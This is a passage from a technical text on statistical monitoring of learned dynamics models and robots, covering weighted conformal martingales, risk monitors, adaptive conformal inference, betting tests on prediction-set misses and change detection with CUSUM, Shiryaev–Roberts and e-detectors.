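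Two recent papers offer ways to check the weights. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) compares the weighted distribution of the old scores with the distribution of the new ones. A mismatch means that the dynamics have changed or the weights are wrong, but it doesn't show which. A match doesn't confirm that the dynamics are unchanged or that the weights are right. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) tests whether the reweighted old inputs resemble the new ones, without using any outcomes. If they do and the weighted monitor still raises an alarm, the dynamics are more likely to have changed. However, the method requires a correction fixed before monitoring starts, while WATCH keeps updating its correction.

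### Reading two monitors together

WATCH runs an ordinary conformal martingale on the inputs alone, with each input's distance from its nearest neighbour as the score. When this martingale passes a threshold, reweighting begins. Together, the two monitors give a diagnosis:

| Input monitor | Weighted monitor | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Conditions changed, and the weights correct for it |
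| Alarm | Alarm | Conditions changed too much to correct for |
| No alarm | Alarm | The dynamics changed |

In a controlled system, this diagnosis can easily be wrong. A change in the dynamics usually alters which states the system visits. For example, wind on the line of cells pushes the robot towards higher-numbered cells, so an input monitor would eventually raise an alarm too, and the table would give changed operating conditions as the cause. The same happens if the vehicle's tyres wear out just as it changes route.

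Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on tabular and image data, not on controlled systems. In one experiment with medical expenditure data, the population shifted towards younger, better-educated patients after 500 observations. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm, even though the prediction intervals still covered at least the intended 90% of outcomes. WATCH's weighted martingale raised no alarm, and its prediction intervals narrowed after the shift.

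They then changed how the outcomes depended on the inputs and measured the average delay over 200 runs, with a 1% limit on false alarms. The last column is for a monitor that tests whether the intervals miss too often.

| Data | Weighted martingale | Ordinary martingale | Miss-rate monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenditure | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

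Weighting therefore added almost no delay. The miss-rate monitor was slower partly because it used only whether each interval missed, while the martingales used the rank of every error.

On images with mild, harmless corruption, the weighted martingale averaged 7.3 unnecessary alarms on handwritten digits and 12.2 on photographs, compared with 25.4 and 34.3 for the ordinary one. It also missed slightly more of the mild corruptions that should have raised an alarm. On the most severely corrupted photographs, its average delay was 130 observations, compared with 170 for the ordinary martingale.

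### Which alarm comes first

In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues run several learned monitors at once and treat the first alarm as a sign of what caused the change. Each is a recency predictor like the one described earlier for the taxiing aircraft, with the same alarm threshold of 100. One monitor compares the aircraft's camera images, and another compares its heading and distance from the centreline. A worn sensor should affect the images first, while a new airport with a wider runway should affect the path. A third monitor uses features from an image network that respond to brightness.

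The table shows the average number of samples before each alarm.

| Change | Image monitor | Path monitor | Brightness monitor | Correct monitor first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded images | 15.5 | 26.2 | No alarm | 100% |
| New airport | 22.7 | 16.4 | No alarm | 100% |
| Darker images | 23.0 | 28.8 | 17.7 | 89% |

The image and path monitors responded to all three changes, so the diagnosis depends on the order of the alarms. The brightness result is also somewhat favourable because the experimenters chose the network layer that had detected a brightness change fastest.

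A correct diagnosis made a large difference to the repair. The mean squared error of the aircraft's position estimates was 0.17 before the changes, and these were the errors afterwards:

| Change | No repair | General retraining | Wrong repair | Right repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded images | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

The right repair for degraded images was a new sensor, and for the new airport it was retraining with more weight on recent data. In longer simulations of 1,000 steps, repairs prompted by the monitors prevented all crashes, while scheduled maintenance averaged 3.5 to 5.6 crashes. Maintenance scheduled twice as often as the changes occurred had a lower average error than the monitors (0.248 versus 0.281) but still allowed crashes.

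Each monitor has a 1% limit on false alarms, so the three together have a limit of 3%. Nothing limits the chance of a wrong diagnosis. Hindy and colleagues acknowledge that their changes do not fit neatly into covariate or concept shift. None of the monitors tests whether the same state and action still lead to the same next state. Worn tyres would alter the aircraft's path, so the path monitor might well raise the first alarm and prompt retraining for a new airport.

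### Testing for harm instead

An operator may care less about why the errors changed than about whether they have become too large. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test this directly. The user chooses a bounded loss, such as 1 for a large error and 0 otherwise, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The *risk* is the expected loss. The monitor computes an upper bound $U$ on the risk under the old conditions and a confidence sequence with lower limit $L_t$ for the average risk since deployment, and raises an alarm when

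$$L_t > U + \varepsilon .$$

The false-alarm probability is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. The new observations must be independent, but their distribution may keep changing.

With a tolerance of five percentage points, this monitor responds to a different set of changes than the others do. The table shows which monitors would eventually raise an alarm for the delivery vehicle, assuming the weighted monitor has the correct ratio.

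| Situation | Large errors | Ordinary conformal | Weighted conformal | Risk monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gravel route, sound tyres | 27.5% | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Old route, badly worn tyres | 27.5% | Alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| No gravel, sound tyres | 5% | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| No gravel, slightly worn tyres | 9.5% | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |

Averaging the rate of large errors since deployment can delay detection of a change for a long time. If the vehicle has driven 10,000 steps with a 9.5% rate of large errors and the rate then jumps to 27.5%, the average takes another 3,846 steps to exceed 14.5%. Until then the null hypothesis is true, so any alarm would be a false alarm.

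A risk monitor requires the true outcomes, called *labels*. For many models, such as medical classifiers, labels arrive late or never. A one-step dynamics model gets a label at every step, because the next observed state can be compared with the last prediction. The label for a prediction ten steps ahead arrives ten steps later. Labels are only as accurate as the sensors, and they cover only the actions the controller took.

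*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends risk monitoring to classifiers that keep updating themselves on unlabelled data. The method compares the average risk of the successive versions with the original model's risk, using the model's uncertainty in place of labels. Suppose the model is unsure about 40% of new images, and was unsure but correct on 10% of a labelled set. If the share of unsure but correct predictions has not risen, the model must be misclassifying at least 30% of the new images. The method's actual assumption is slightly weaker, because confident mistakes can offset a rise in that share, but checking it requires the missing labels.

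In Schirmer and colleagues' experiments, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps on severely corrupted images for all the main adaptation methods. It also caught a model that had collapsed into giving every image the same label. For methods that update only the last layer, uncertainty did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough, and the monitor missed severe changes until the researchers replaced uncertainty with a distance measure. If its assumption holds, the label-free test can never raise an alarm before the version with labels, so there is little reason to use it for a dynamics model whose next state is observable.

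### Should a harmless change raise an alarm?

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should not raise an alarm for a harmless shift, because unnecessary alarms delay deployment and add to its cost. They also found that conformal martingales behaved similarly under two slow drifts, one that barely affected a classifier's accuracy and one that seriously reduced it. Harm is also hard to judge by looking at the data. Of several ways of corrupting images of handwritten digits, only moving the digit within the image consistently harmed a network's performance, although this arguably looked the mildest to the human eye. In both cases, measuring the loss shows whether the shift is harmful.

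But the result depends on the chosen loss and on current conditions. The slightly worn tyres in the last row of the table do not raise the overall error rate, because the vehicle no longer drives on gravel. The fault may become dangerous if the vehicle returns to its old route, and even before then, a safety proof that relied on the old dynamics no longer holds. An average error can also hide a few very bad predictions made when the vehicle is near a cliff.

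Waiting for harm before responding can leave too little time to prevent it. In the earlier experiment at dusk, the recency predictor raised its alarm at about 5:12 pm, more than an hour before the aircraft began to fail consistently. That was too early to stop the aircraft, but not too early to switch on its lights. An operator can use both kinds of monitor by responding to evidence of any change with a minor measure, such as an inspection or a lower speed limit, and reserving a full stop for evidence that a safety-relevant loss has risen.

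## What online conformal prediction does and does not detect

A risk monitor tracks the loss from a model's predictions without changing them. *Online conformal prediction* adjusts the prediction sets after every observation so that the fraction that miss the true outcome stays close to a target rate, even while the system changes. It responds to the same errors as a risk monitor but never raises an alarm, and the better it adapts, the less evidence of a change remains in the misses.

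### Adjusting the set after every step

The best-known version is *adaptive conformal inference* (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. At step $t$, the prediction set contains every next state whose nonconformity score is at most the $1-\alpha_t$ quantile of earlier scores. If $\alpha_t = 0.1$ and the score is the position error, the set reaches as far from the predicted position as 90% of the earlier errors did. After seeing the next state, ACI updates

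$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{miss}_t),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the state fell outside the set and 0 otherwise. Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, not a false-alarm probability, and $\gamma$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which widens the next set, and a hit raises it by 0.001.

The proof of ACI's guarantee is short. If $\alpha_t$ is below 0, the set contains every possible state, so it cannot miss and $\alpha_t$ rises. If $\alpha_t$ is above 1, the set is empty, so it must miss and $\alpha_t$ falls. No update is larger than $\gamma$, so $\alpha_t$ always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps with $m_T$ misses gives

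$$\alpha_{T+1} = \alpha_1 + \gamma\,(\alpha T - m_T),$$

and since $\alpha_{T+1}$ lies in that range,

$$\left|\frac{m_T}{T} - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

The argument requires no assumptions about how the data are generated, so it holds when states are dependent, when the controller learns, and even when an adversary chooses each state.

For $\alpha_1 = \alpha = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and 1,000 steps, the bound is 0.091, which limits the observed miss rate to between 0.9% and 19.1%. The upper limit is loose because the formula applies the larger of the two one-sided bounds to both directions. Since $\alpha_t$ starts only 0.1 above zero, the same argument allows at most 11 misses more than the intended 100, but up to 91 fewer.

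### What later versions change

Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, adjust the size of the set directly. If $q_t$ is the largest score the set allows, their *quantile tracker* uses

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(\text{miss}_t - \alpha).$$

This gives a similar long-run bound as long as the scores are bounded, and it does not jump to an infinite set after a run of misses. The method then adds two terms modelled on the PID controllers common in engineering. One responds to the accumulated excess of misses, and becomes strong enough to guarantee the long-run rate even when the scores are unbounded. The other is a second model that forecasts the next threshold. In forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, the official 80% intervals missed in 8 of 10 weeks during the winter wave of 2020–21. The adjusted intervals missed in 3, because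 the second model had learned from errors in other states.

Other variants change the step size. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, prove that the threshold does not converge if the step is constant. Even with a fixed model and independent draws from one distribution, the tracker keeps returning to sets that are certain to miss the outcome and sets that are certain to contain it. The proof assumes a rational target rate. If the steps shrink slightly faster than $1/\sqrt t$, the threshold converges to the correct value, and the long-run guarantee still holds for arbitrary data. However, the tracker then responds slowly to later changes, since a step proportional to $t^{-0.6}$ is about 250 times smaller after 10,000 steps than at the start. Users can reset the step size when they suspect a change, but they need another method to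 detect the change.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022) proposes running ACI with several step sizes in parallel and favouring those that have recently done well. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a *strongly adaptive* method that starts a new tracker at every step and gives each a limited lifetime, so some trackers have seen only recent data. This method's performance guarantee covers every stretch of the run, whatever its length, whereas ACI can balance too many misses in one period against too few in another.

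A very tight long-run guarantee also forces ACI to sometimes use sets that are too wide, even if nothing has changed. With the settings above, ACI never has more than 11 excess misses. A perfect 90% set with independent misses has no such limit, and the standard deviation of its number of misses reaches 11 after about 1,300 steps and keeps growing. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, show how tight a guarantee can be before this problem begins. They consider algorithms that must keep the miss rate over $T$ steps within a constant times $T^{-\beta}$ of its target on every data sequence. For $\beta$ up to 1/2, such an algorithm can still match the accuracy of ordinary conformal prediction on independent data, up to a constant factor. For larger $\beta$, which includes ACI with a constant step ($\beta = 1$), the unavoidable number of disagreements with a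 perfectly calibrated set grows like $T^\beta$.

### A correct miss rate with useless sets

The long-run guarantee can hold for prediction sets that contain no information. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a "Trivial Predictor" that ignores the data. For a 10% target miss rate, it outputs the set of all possible states nine times and the empty set once, then repeats. It misses exactly once in every ten steps, so its miss rate is closer to the target than ACI's.

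A predictor can have the right miss probability at every step and still be uninformative. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) gives an example that randomly outputs the empty set with probability $\alpha$ and the set of all possible outcomes otherwise. Averaged over this random choice, its miss probability is exactly $\alpha$ at every step. Bhatnagar and colleagues therefore also bound the *regret*, which compares the tracker's losses with those of the best fixed width chosen in hindsight. The loss grows when a set is too narrow or needlessly wide, so the trivial predictor does badly.

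Regret bounds still do not limit false alarms, because online conformal methods raise no alarms. A false-alarm guarantee applies only while nothing is wrong, whereas ACI guarantees the same long-run miss rate whether or not there is a fault, and does not control when the misses occur. If a fault suddenly makes every error larger than any in a fixed set of reference scores, ACI with the settings above misses 12 times in a row before its prediction set becomes infinite. A robot beside a cliff could fall during those 12 steps.

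### Where the drift goes

Suppose a robot's position errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 cm, and the standard deviation slowly rises to 2 cm over 10,000 steps as its wheels wear. A 90% interval needs to extend 1.645 cm either side of the prediction at first and 3.29 cm at the end. If the interval keeps its original width, by the end it misses 41% of the time.

A quantile tracker with $\eta = 0.05$ widens the interval as the errors grow. Rearranging its update rule shows how many extra misses this takes:

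$$m_T - \alpha T = \frac{q_{T+1} - q_1}{\eta} \approx \frac{1.645}{0.05} \approx 33.$$

There are about 1,033 misses instead of 1,000. If misses were independent, their count would have a standard deviation of 30 even without wear, so the miss rate is not a useful sign that the errors have doubled. The doubling is visible in the width, which has also doubled.

Gibbs and Candès saw the same kind of absorption when they tested ACI on volatility forecasts for 12 stocks. For Fannie Mae, a fixed method missed far too often during the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's miss rate, averaged over two-year windows, stayed within the range expected if misses were independent with probability 10%, so a plot of that rate alone would not reveal the crisis.

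*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of update as reinvesting the evidence. A betting monitor and a tracker both accumulate the differences $\text{miss}_t - \alpha$, but the monitor uses them to trigger an alarm and the tracker to resize the set.

An operator should therefore record the interval width. But a limit on the width is not automatically a valid test, because a constant-step tracker's width fluctuates even when nothing has changed, and the operator would have to calculate the false-alarm probability for any given limit. The width can also grow because the robot has moved to rougher ground, and a model that keeps learning may adapt to the drift before it affects the width.

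### Betting on the misses of a frozen set

To turn misses into a test, the operator keeps the rule for the prediction set fixed and bets that it misses too often. Timans and colleagues multiply the wealth at each step by

$$1 + \lambda\,(\text{miss}_t - \alpha), \qquad 0 \le \lambda < \frac1\alpha .$$

The upper limit on $\lambda$ keeps the factor positive after a hit. If the miss probability at every step is at most $\alpha$ given the past, the wealth is a test supermartingale, so raising an alarm when it reaches 20 limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 5%.

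Suppose the target is 10% and the set really misses 20% of the time. The best stake is $\lambda = 1.11$, which doubles the wealth after a miss and multiplies it by 0.889 after a hit. The growth rate is

$$0.2 \ln 2 + 0.8 \ln 0.889 \approx 0.044,$$

so the alarm comes after about 67 steps. Recording only hits and misses discards some evidence. If the misses doubled because the standard deviation of normal errors rose by 28%, a gambler who bet on the size of each error could raise the alarm after about 40 steps.

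In practice, the gambler has to estimate the miss rate. Timans and colleagues use a quick approximation to the best stake,

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\hat\mu - \alpha}{\hat\sigma^2 + (\hat\mu - \alpha)^2},$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of past misses. They set the stake to zero if this is negative and cap it at $1/(2\alpha)$. The approximation is cautious here. Even with the true values for a 20% miss rate, it gives $\lambda = 0.59$ and an alarm after about 82 steps.

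The same bets are almost useless on ACI's own misses. With $\gamma = 0.01$, ACI can never have more than 11 excess misses, so the log-wealth of a gambler who always stakes $\lambda = 1.11$ is at most $8.9 - 0.037\,T$ after $T$ steps. After step 161, the wealth cannot reach 20, whatever happens to the robot. The alarm therefore needs a frozen set, even if the controller uses an adaptive one.

Timans and colleagues tested the method on satellite images of land use. They trained a classifier on the first 11 years of data and monitored its prediction sets on images from the next five, setting both the permitted miss rate and the false-alarm probability to 10%. Their bets gave the shortest delays among the methods with false-alarm control. Simply comparing the running miss rate with 10% led to some premature alarms. They also ran the test on records from a naval gas turbine, with an interval around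 each prediction of compressor wear. As conditions shifted, the monitor eventually rejected nearly all the candidate interval widths.

The null hypothesis concerns the miss probability at each step, not the average over steps. On the delivery vehicle's old route, large errors occur on 9.5% of all steps but on 50% of gravel steps. During a long stretch of gravel, a stake of 1.11 would raise the wealth from 1 to 20 in about 10 steps. The resulting alarm would be correct even though the tyres are sound. An operator who wants to ignore such stretches can test the average with Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk monitor, but its guarantee requires independent observations.

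### No frozen set misses exactly 10%

Suppose engineers collect 1,000 errors from a robot that is working properly and use the 100th largest as the half-width of a 90% interval. If the errors are exchangeable, conformal prediction guarantees that the next error has at most a 10% chance of falling outside the interval. This probability is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers could have collected. The width they got from their own set has its own miss rate, which will be slightly above or below 10%.

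For independent errors with a continuous distribution, the miss rate follows a Beta distribution. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues' textbook, its variance with $n$ calibration errors is about

$$\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}.$$

With $n = 1{,}000$, the standard deviation of the true miss rate across calibration sets is just under one percentage point. About one calibration set in seven gives a true miss rate above 11%.

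If the true miss rate is 11%, the best bet against 10% has a growth rate of only 0.00054, but it still raises an alarm after about 5,500 steps, even though the dynamics have not changed. As with a slightly inaccurate learned model, the alarm is correct, because the miss rate does exceed 10%, but it is of little use. Nearly half of all calibration sets give a miss rate above 10%, and a betting strategy that learns the rate will eventually raise an alarm for every one of them.

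*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) says that a calibration set of 1,000 is sufficient for most purposes. Continuous monitoring is an exception. As with a slip probability estimated from $n$ moves, an error of one standard deviation leads to an alarm after about $6n$ steps, so using ten times as much data only delays the alarm tenfold. Valentin describes the same problem in calibration checks, where a large enough sample reveals even a negligible error, and recommends deciding beforehand how much error to tolerate.

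One remedy is to test against a higher miss rate. With 1,000 calibration errors, the true rate exceeds 12% for only about 2% of calibration sets, so the operator can test against 12% and raise the alarm threshold from 20 to 40, which keeps the total false-alarm probability below 5%. The upper bound $U$ in Podkopaev and Ramdas's risk monitor serves the same purpose. However, testing against 12% with the higher threshold delays detection. If the miss rate rises to 20%, the alarm takes about 142 steps instead of 67, and a rise to 11.9% may never trigger one.

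*Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection* (2026) also adds a tolerance, fixed in advance, to the nominal miss rate. Its test can be restricted to steps in one operating condition, such as gravel, if that condition is known before the prediction. Another approach is to collect enough calibration data beforehand. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the Beta distribution to choose the size of the calibration set when predicting which states a system can reach. It takes roughly 3,800 independent errors to be 97.5% confident that a set with a nominal miss rate of 10% has a true miss rate below 11%. Consecutive errors from one run may depend on each other, so many more may be needed.

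Conformal test martingales with a growing reference set avoid this problem because their p-values account for the limited number of earlier scores. But these martingales require exchangeable scores, while the miss test requires only a bound on the miss probability.

### Robots that adjust their own safety margins

Most robotics applications use online conformal prediction for control rather than for raising alarms. An early example is *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2023) by Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues. Their planner predicts where other moving objects will go, avoids regions around those predictions, and resizes the regions as new observations arrive. They tested it on a simulated drone avoiding a flying frisbee. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds this kind of online adjustment to a planner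 that searches for a path by random sampling.

*Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Conformal Prediction* (2025) applies the idea to learned dynamics models. It fits a group of models, each made of a few simple equations, and adjusts the width of their prediction intervals with the first two terms of conformal PID control. It omits the forecasting term because the equations themselves can be updated with incoming data.

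*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses ACI with Dreamer, whose world model predicts compressed codes for future observations. The nonconformity score is the distance between the predicted code and the code an encoder computes from the actual camera images. ACI turns past distances into a radius around the next prediction. A safety filter then searches within that radius for the code that a separate network rates least safe. If that safety rating is too low, a backup policy takes over.

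In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The prediction error rose at once, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle. With the competing filters, it crashed. One of them measured disagreement within a group of networks, but the networks all made the same wrong prediction. Another, ACoFi, also used ACI, but its score measured whether the safety network's ratings were consistent with one another. That score stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up.

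Cao and Bansal also ran 480 hardware tests in which a robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed recorded movements, half of which had originally failed, and counted how many failures each filter prevented. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, the best competing filter prevented half as many failures as theirs. In a simulation of an arm moving a globe past a vase, their filter reduced failures when the world model no longer matched the system, but left more tasks unfinished, partly because the main policy had not learned to resume after an intervention.

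An infinite set would be useless to this filter, so Cao and Bansal cap the radius, which weakens the long-run guarantee. With their hardware settings, the error exceeds the radius in at most a fraction $0.45 + 17/T$ of a run's $T$ steps, with probability at least 75%. For a ten-second run at 15 steps per second, the bound is 56%. It also requires new runs to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, which may not hold once the filter starts to intervene. Cao and Bansal state that the method gives no formal safety guarantee. The number of failures it prevented is much better evidence for it than the bound.

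An operator could add an alarm by comparing the same errors with a fixed radius and betting on the misses. The cap would be a poor choice for that radius because it comes from only 30 calibration runs, with a nominal 25% of runs exceeding the permitted error level. By the variance formula above, the true percentage has a standard deviation of nearly 8 percentage points, so a test against exactly 25% could easily raise an alarm even if the robot had not changed.

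## Detecting a change that comes at an unknown time

Most of the delays given so far are for faults already present when the betting starts. A real robot usually works properly for hours or months before something breaks, so the delay that matters is the time from the fault to the alarm. With a plain test martingale, this delay can be as long as the fault-free period that came before. Several newer methods avoid this problem, but they differ in how they limit false alarms.

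### Two limits on false alarms

Ville's inequality limits the *false-alarm probability* over the whole run, however long it lasts. Change detection more often uses the *average run length*, the expected number of steps to the first false alarm. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours, so an average run length of at least a million steps allows, on average, one false alarm every 28 hours. A fleet of 100 such robots could then have one about every 17 minutes.

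Bhattacharyya and Ramdas point out that no monitor can have both a finite average run length and a false-alarm probability below 1. If there is a 95% chance that no false alarm ever comes, the expected time to the first one is infinite.

The average run length is a weak guarantee by itself. Suppose a monitor tosses a coin at the first step, raises an alarm on heads, and otherwise waits two million steps before raising one. Its average run length is about a million, but half of its runs start with a false alarm. Ramdas (2026) shows in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that methods based on *e-detectors*, explained below, give a stronger guarantee. If their guaranteed average run length is $b$, the chance of a false alarm within the first $t$ steps is at most $t/b$. With $b$ at one million, this bound is 3.6% for the first hour (36,000 steps). The bound also holds if an operator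 decides during monitoring when to end the period, with the period's expected length in place of $t$.

### Wealth lost while nothing is wrong

The earlier bet on a shift of half a standard deviation loses an average of 0.125 of log-wealth per step while the model is right, and gains the same amount per step once the shift occurs. If the wheel wears out after an hour, or 36,000 steps, the gambler needs another hour to get back to a wealth of 1.

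The same thing happens to conformal test martingales. In an example by Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, the scores are uniform between 0 and 1 before the change and slightly more likely to be high afterwards, and the gambler always places the bet suited to the new distribution. They prove that when the quiet period is long, the delay is almost certain to exceed 9% of it. This lower limit is very loose, since it is derived by taking every p-value after the change to be the best possible one for the gambler.

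### New data in the reference set

A second problem is that a standard conformal martingale compares each score with all earlier scores, so after a change the new scores enter the reference set and later ones look less unusual. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, call this *test-time contamination*. In the wine experiments described earlier, in which red wines followed white ones, Vovk and colleagues found that one of their three martingales with absolute errors as scores stopped growing about 900 red wines after the switch, because red wine had become the "new normal".

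A rough calculation shows how much evidence this costs. Suppose the scores are normal with standard deviation 1, and their mean rises by a small amount $D$ after $T$ steps. After $k$ more steps, a share $T/(T+k)$ of the reference set is still old, so its mean has moved up by $Dk/(T+k)$. A new score exceeds that mean by only

$$D - \frac{Dk}{T+k} = \frac{DT}{T+k}$$

on average. The best growth rate is half the square of this gap. Adding it up over all steps after the change gives

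$$\int_0^\infty \frac{D^2}{2}\,\frac{T^2}{(T+k)^2}\,dk = \frac{D^2\,T}{2}.$$

A gambler can expect to gain at most this much log-wealth from the change, even with perfect bets and an unlimited run. Half of it comes in the first $T$ steps after the change.

To raise an alarm at a wealth of 20, the gambler needs a log-wealth of 3. If the mean shifts by 0.2 after 100 steps, the expected total log-wealth is only 2. Log-wealth varies between runs, so some would still raise an alarm, but even a gambler who knew the size and time of the shift would miss it in more than half of the runs. For the expected total to reach 3, the quiet period must last at least $6/D^2$ steps, which is 150 for a shift of 0.2 and 600 for a shift of 0.1. Scores collected before deployment count towards $T$ if they come from the same distribution, so an operator can prevent the problem by starting with a large reference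 set.

Contamination makes the example with the 9% limit much worse. The gambler loses about $0.041\,T$ in log-wealth during the quiet period. After the change, the gambler gains 0.041 per step at first, but the gains shrink as the reference set fills with new scores, and they turn into losses after about $T$ steps. By then the gambler has won back only about $0.015\,T$, so after a long quiet period the alarm will probably never sound.

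### Why some early changes stay hidden

The limit on early changes also applies beyond conformal methods. A stream whose distribution changes after 100 steps differs from one that follows the new distribution from the start only in the first 100 observations, however long the monitor runs. The second stream contains no change, so a monitor that allows for any distribution must raise no alarm on it 95% of the time. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that for any fixed $T$, there are changes that such a monitor detects with probability at most slightly above 5%.

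Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, give the limit in numbers. If the old distribution is $P$ and the new one $Q$, and the monitor treats both as possible normal behaviour, the probability that it ever raises an alarm is at most

$$\frac{T\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) + \ln 2}{\ln(1/\alpha)}.$$

For a shift of $D$ standard deviations, $T\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is $D^2T/2$, the same quantity as in the calculation above. For a shift of 0.2 standard deviations after 100 steps, the bound is 90% at $\alpha = 5\%$, which is hardly a restriction. At $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, it is 19%.

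This limit does not apply to a monitor that bets against the dynamics model's own probabilities, because its null hypothesis does not include the new distribution. It only has to make up for the wealth it lost before the change.

### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

Two classical methods from the 1950s and 1960s prevent that loss. Let $E_n$ be the payoff of the ticket at step $n$. The *CUSUM* method tops the wealth up to 1 before each bet if it has fallen below 1:

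$$C_n = \max(C_{n-1},\,1)\times E_n .$$

The *Shiryaev–Roberts* method adds a new gambler with one unit at every step and tracks the group's total wealth:

$$R_n = (R_{n-1} + 1)\times E_n .$$

Both statistics start at 0. This is how they develop for the robot's moves to the left, with the ticket that pays 1.8 for a slip and 0.733 for a clean move:

| Step | Outcome | Plain wealth | CUSUM | Shiryaev–Roberts |
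|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | Clean | 0.54 | 0.73 | 1.27 |
| 3 | Slip | 0.97 | 1.80 | 4.09 |
| 4 | Slip | 1.74 | 3.24 | 9.16 |

Because of the extra money, Ville's inequality no longer applies. But if the model is right, the expected value of $R_n$ rises by at most 1 per step, so its expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of steps. If the alarm comes when $R_n$ reaches $b$, the average run length is therefore at least $b$. CUSUM with the same threshold never raises an alarm earlier, so it has the same guarantee. Someone who knows both distributions can lower CUSUM's threshold until its average run length is exactly $b$, and then no other method with an average run length of at least $b$ has a shorter worst-case delay.

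Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, turned this argument into a definition. An *e-detector* is a nonnegative statistic $M$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

at every stopping time $\tau$ when nothing has changed. As with test martingales, the observations do not have to be independent, so an operator can use the tickets against a robust model of a controlled robot in either recursion. The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, which helps when the size of the change is unknown.

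Shin and colleagues tried the method on the points difference in every regular-season game the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team played from 2010 to 2018. They assumed only that no difference exceeds 80 points, and asked for an average run length of 1,000 games, or more than ten seasons. The alarm came in the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned to the team.

Vovk and colleagues applied both recursions to conformal bets on the wine data, after a quiet period of 1,000 white wines. With a neural network and signed errors, CUSUM with a threshold of 10,000 had a median delay of 55 red wines, the same as plain wealth with a threshold of 100. The quiet period had therefore reduced plain wealth by roughly a factor of 100.

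### A fresh start at every step

These recursions do not help if the gambler's capital is in the wrong bets when the change comes. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give an example with two bets on the p-values, a bold one that suits the change and a timid one in the opposite direction. Before the change, the bold bet loses 0.041 of log-wealth per step and the timid one loses 0.010. After 1,000 such steps, the ratio of the bold bet's capital to the timid one's has fallen by a factor of about $e^{31}$. If CUSUM follows the total capital, the total cannot grow until the bold bet has made up this difference.

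Their solution is to divide the capital afresh at every step. For each $k$, a new mixture of bets starts at step $k$ with capital $w_k$, and the monitor tracks the total wealth of all the mixtures that have started. The weights $w_k$ determine the guarantee:

- If every weight is 1, the total is an e-detector, so the threshold sets the average run length.

- If the weights add up to at most 1, all the mixtures share a single unit of capital, and those that have not started yet hold their share in cash. The total is then at most the value of a test martingale, and a threshold of 20 limits the false-alarm probability to 5% for ever.

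With the second choice, a mixture that starts just after the change has only $w_{T+1}$ to begin with. The weights should therefore shrink as slowly as possible. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use

$$w_k = \frac{1}{\ln(e+k-1)} - \frac{1}{\ln(e+k)},$$

which is close to $1/(k \ln^2 k)$ for large $k$. The delay is then approximately

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha) + \ln T + 2\ln\ln T}{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)} .$$

For bets against the model on a known shift of half a standard deviation, these are the approximate delays in steps:

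| Quiet period | Plain wealth, threshold 20 | Restarts, 5% false-alarm probability | Restarts, average run length of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 35 | 110 |
| 1,000 steps | 1,024 | 110 | 110 |
| One hour | 36,024 | 146 | 110 |
| One year | 315 million | 228 | 110 |

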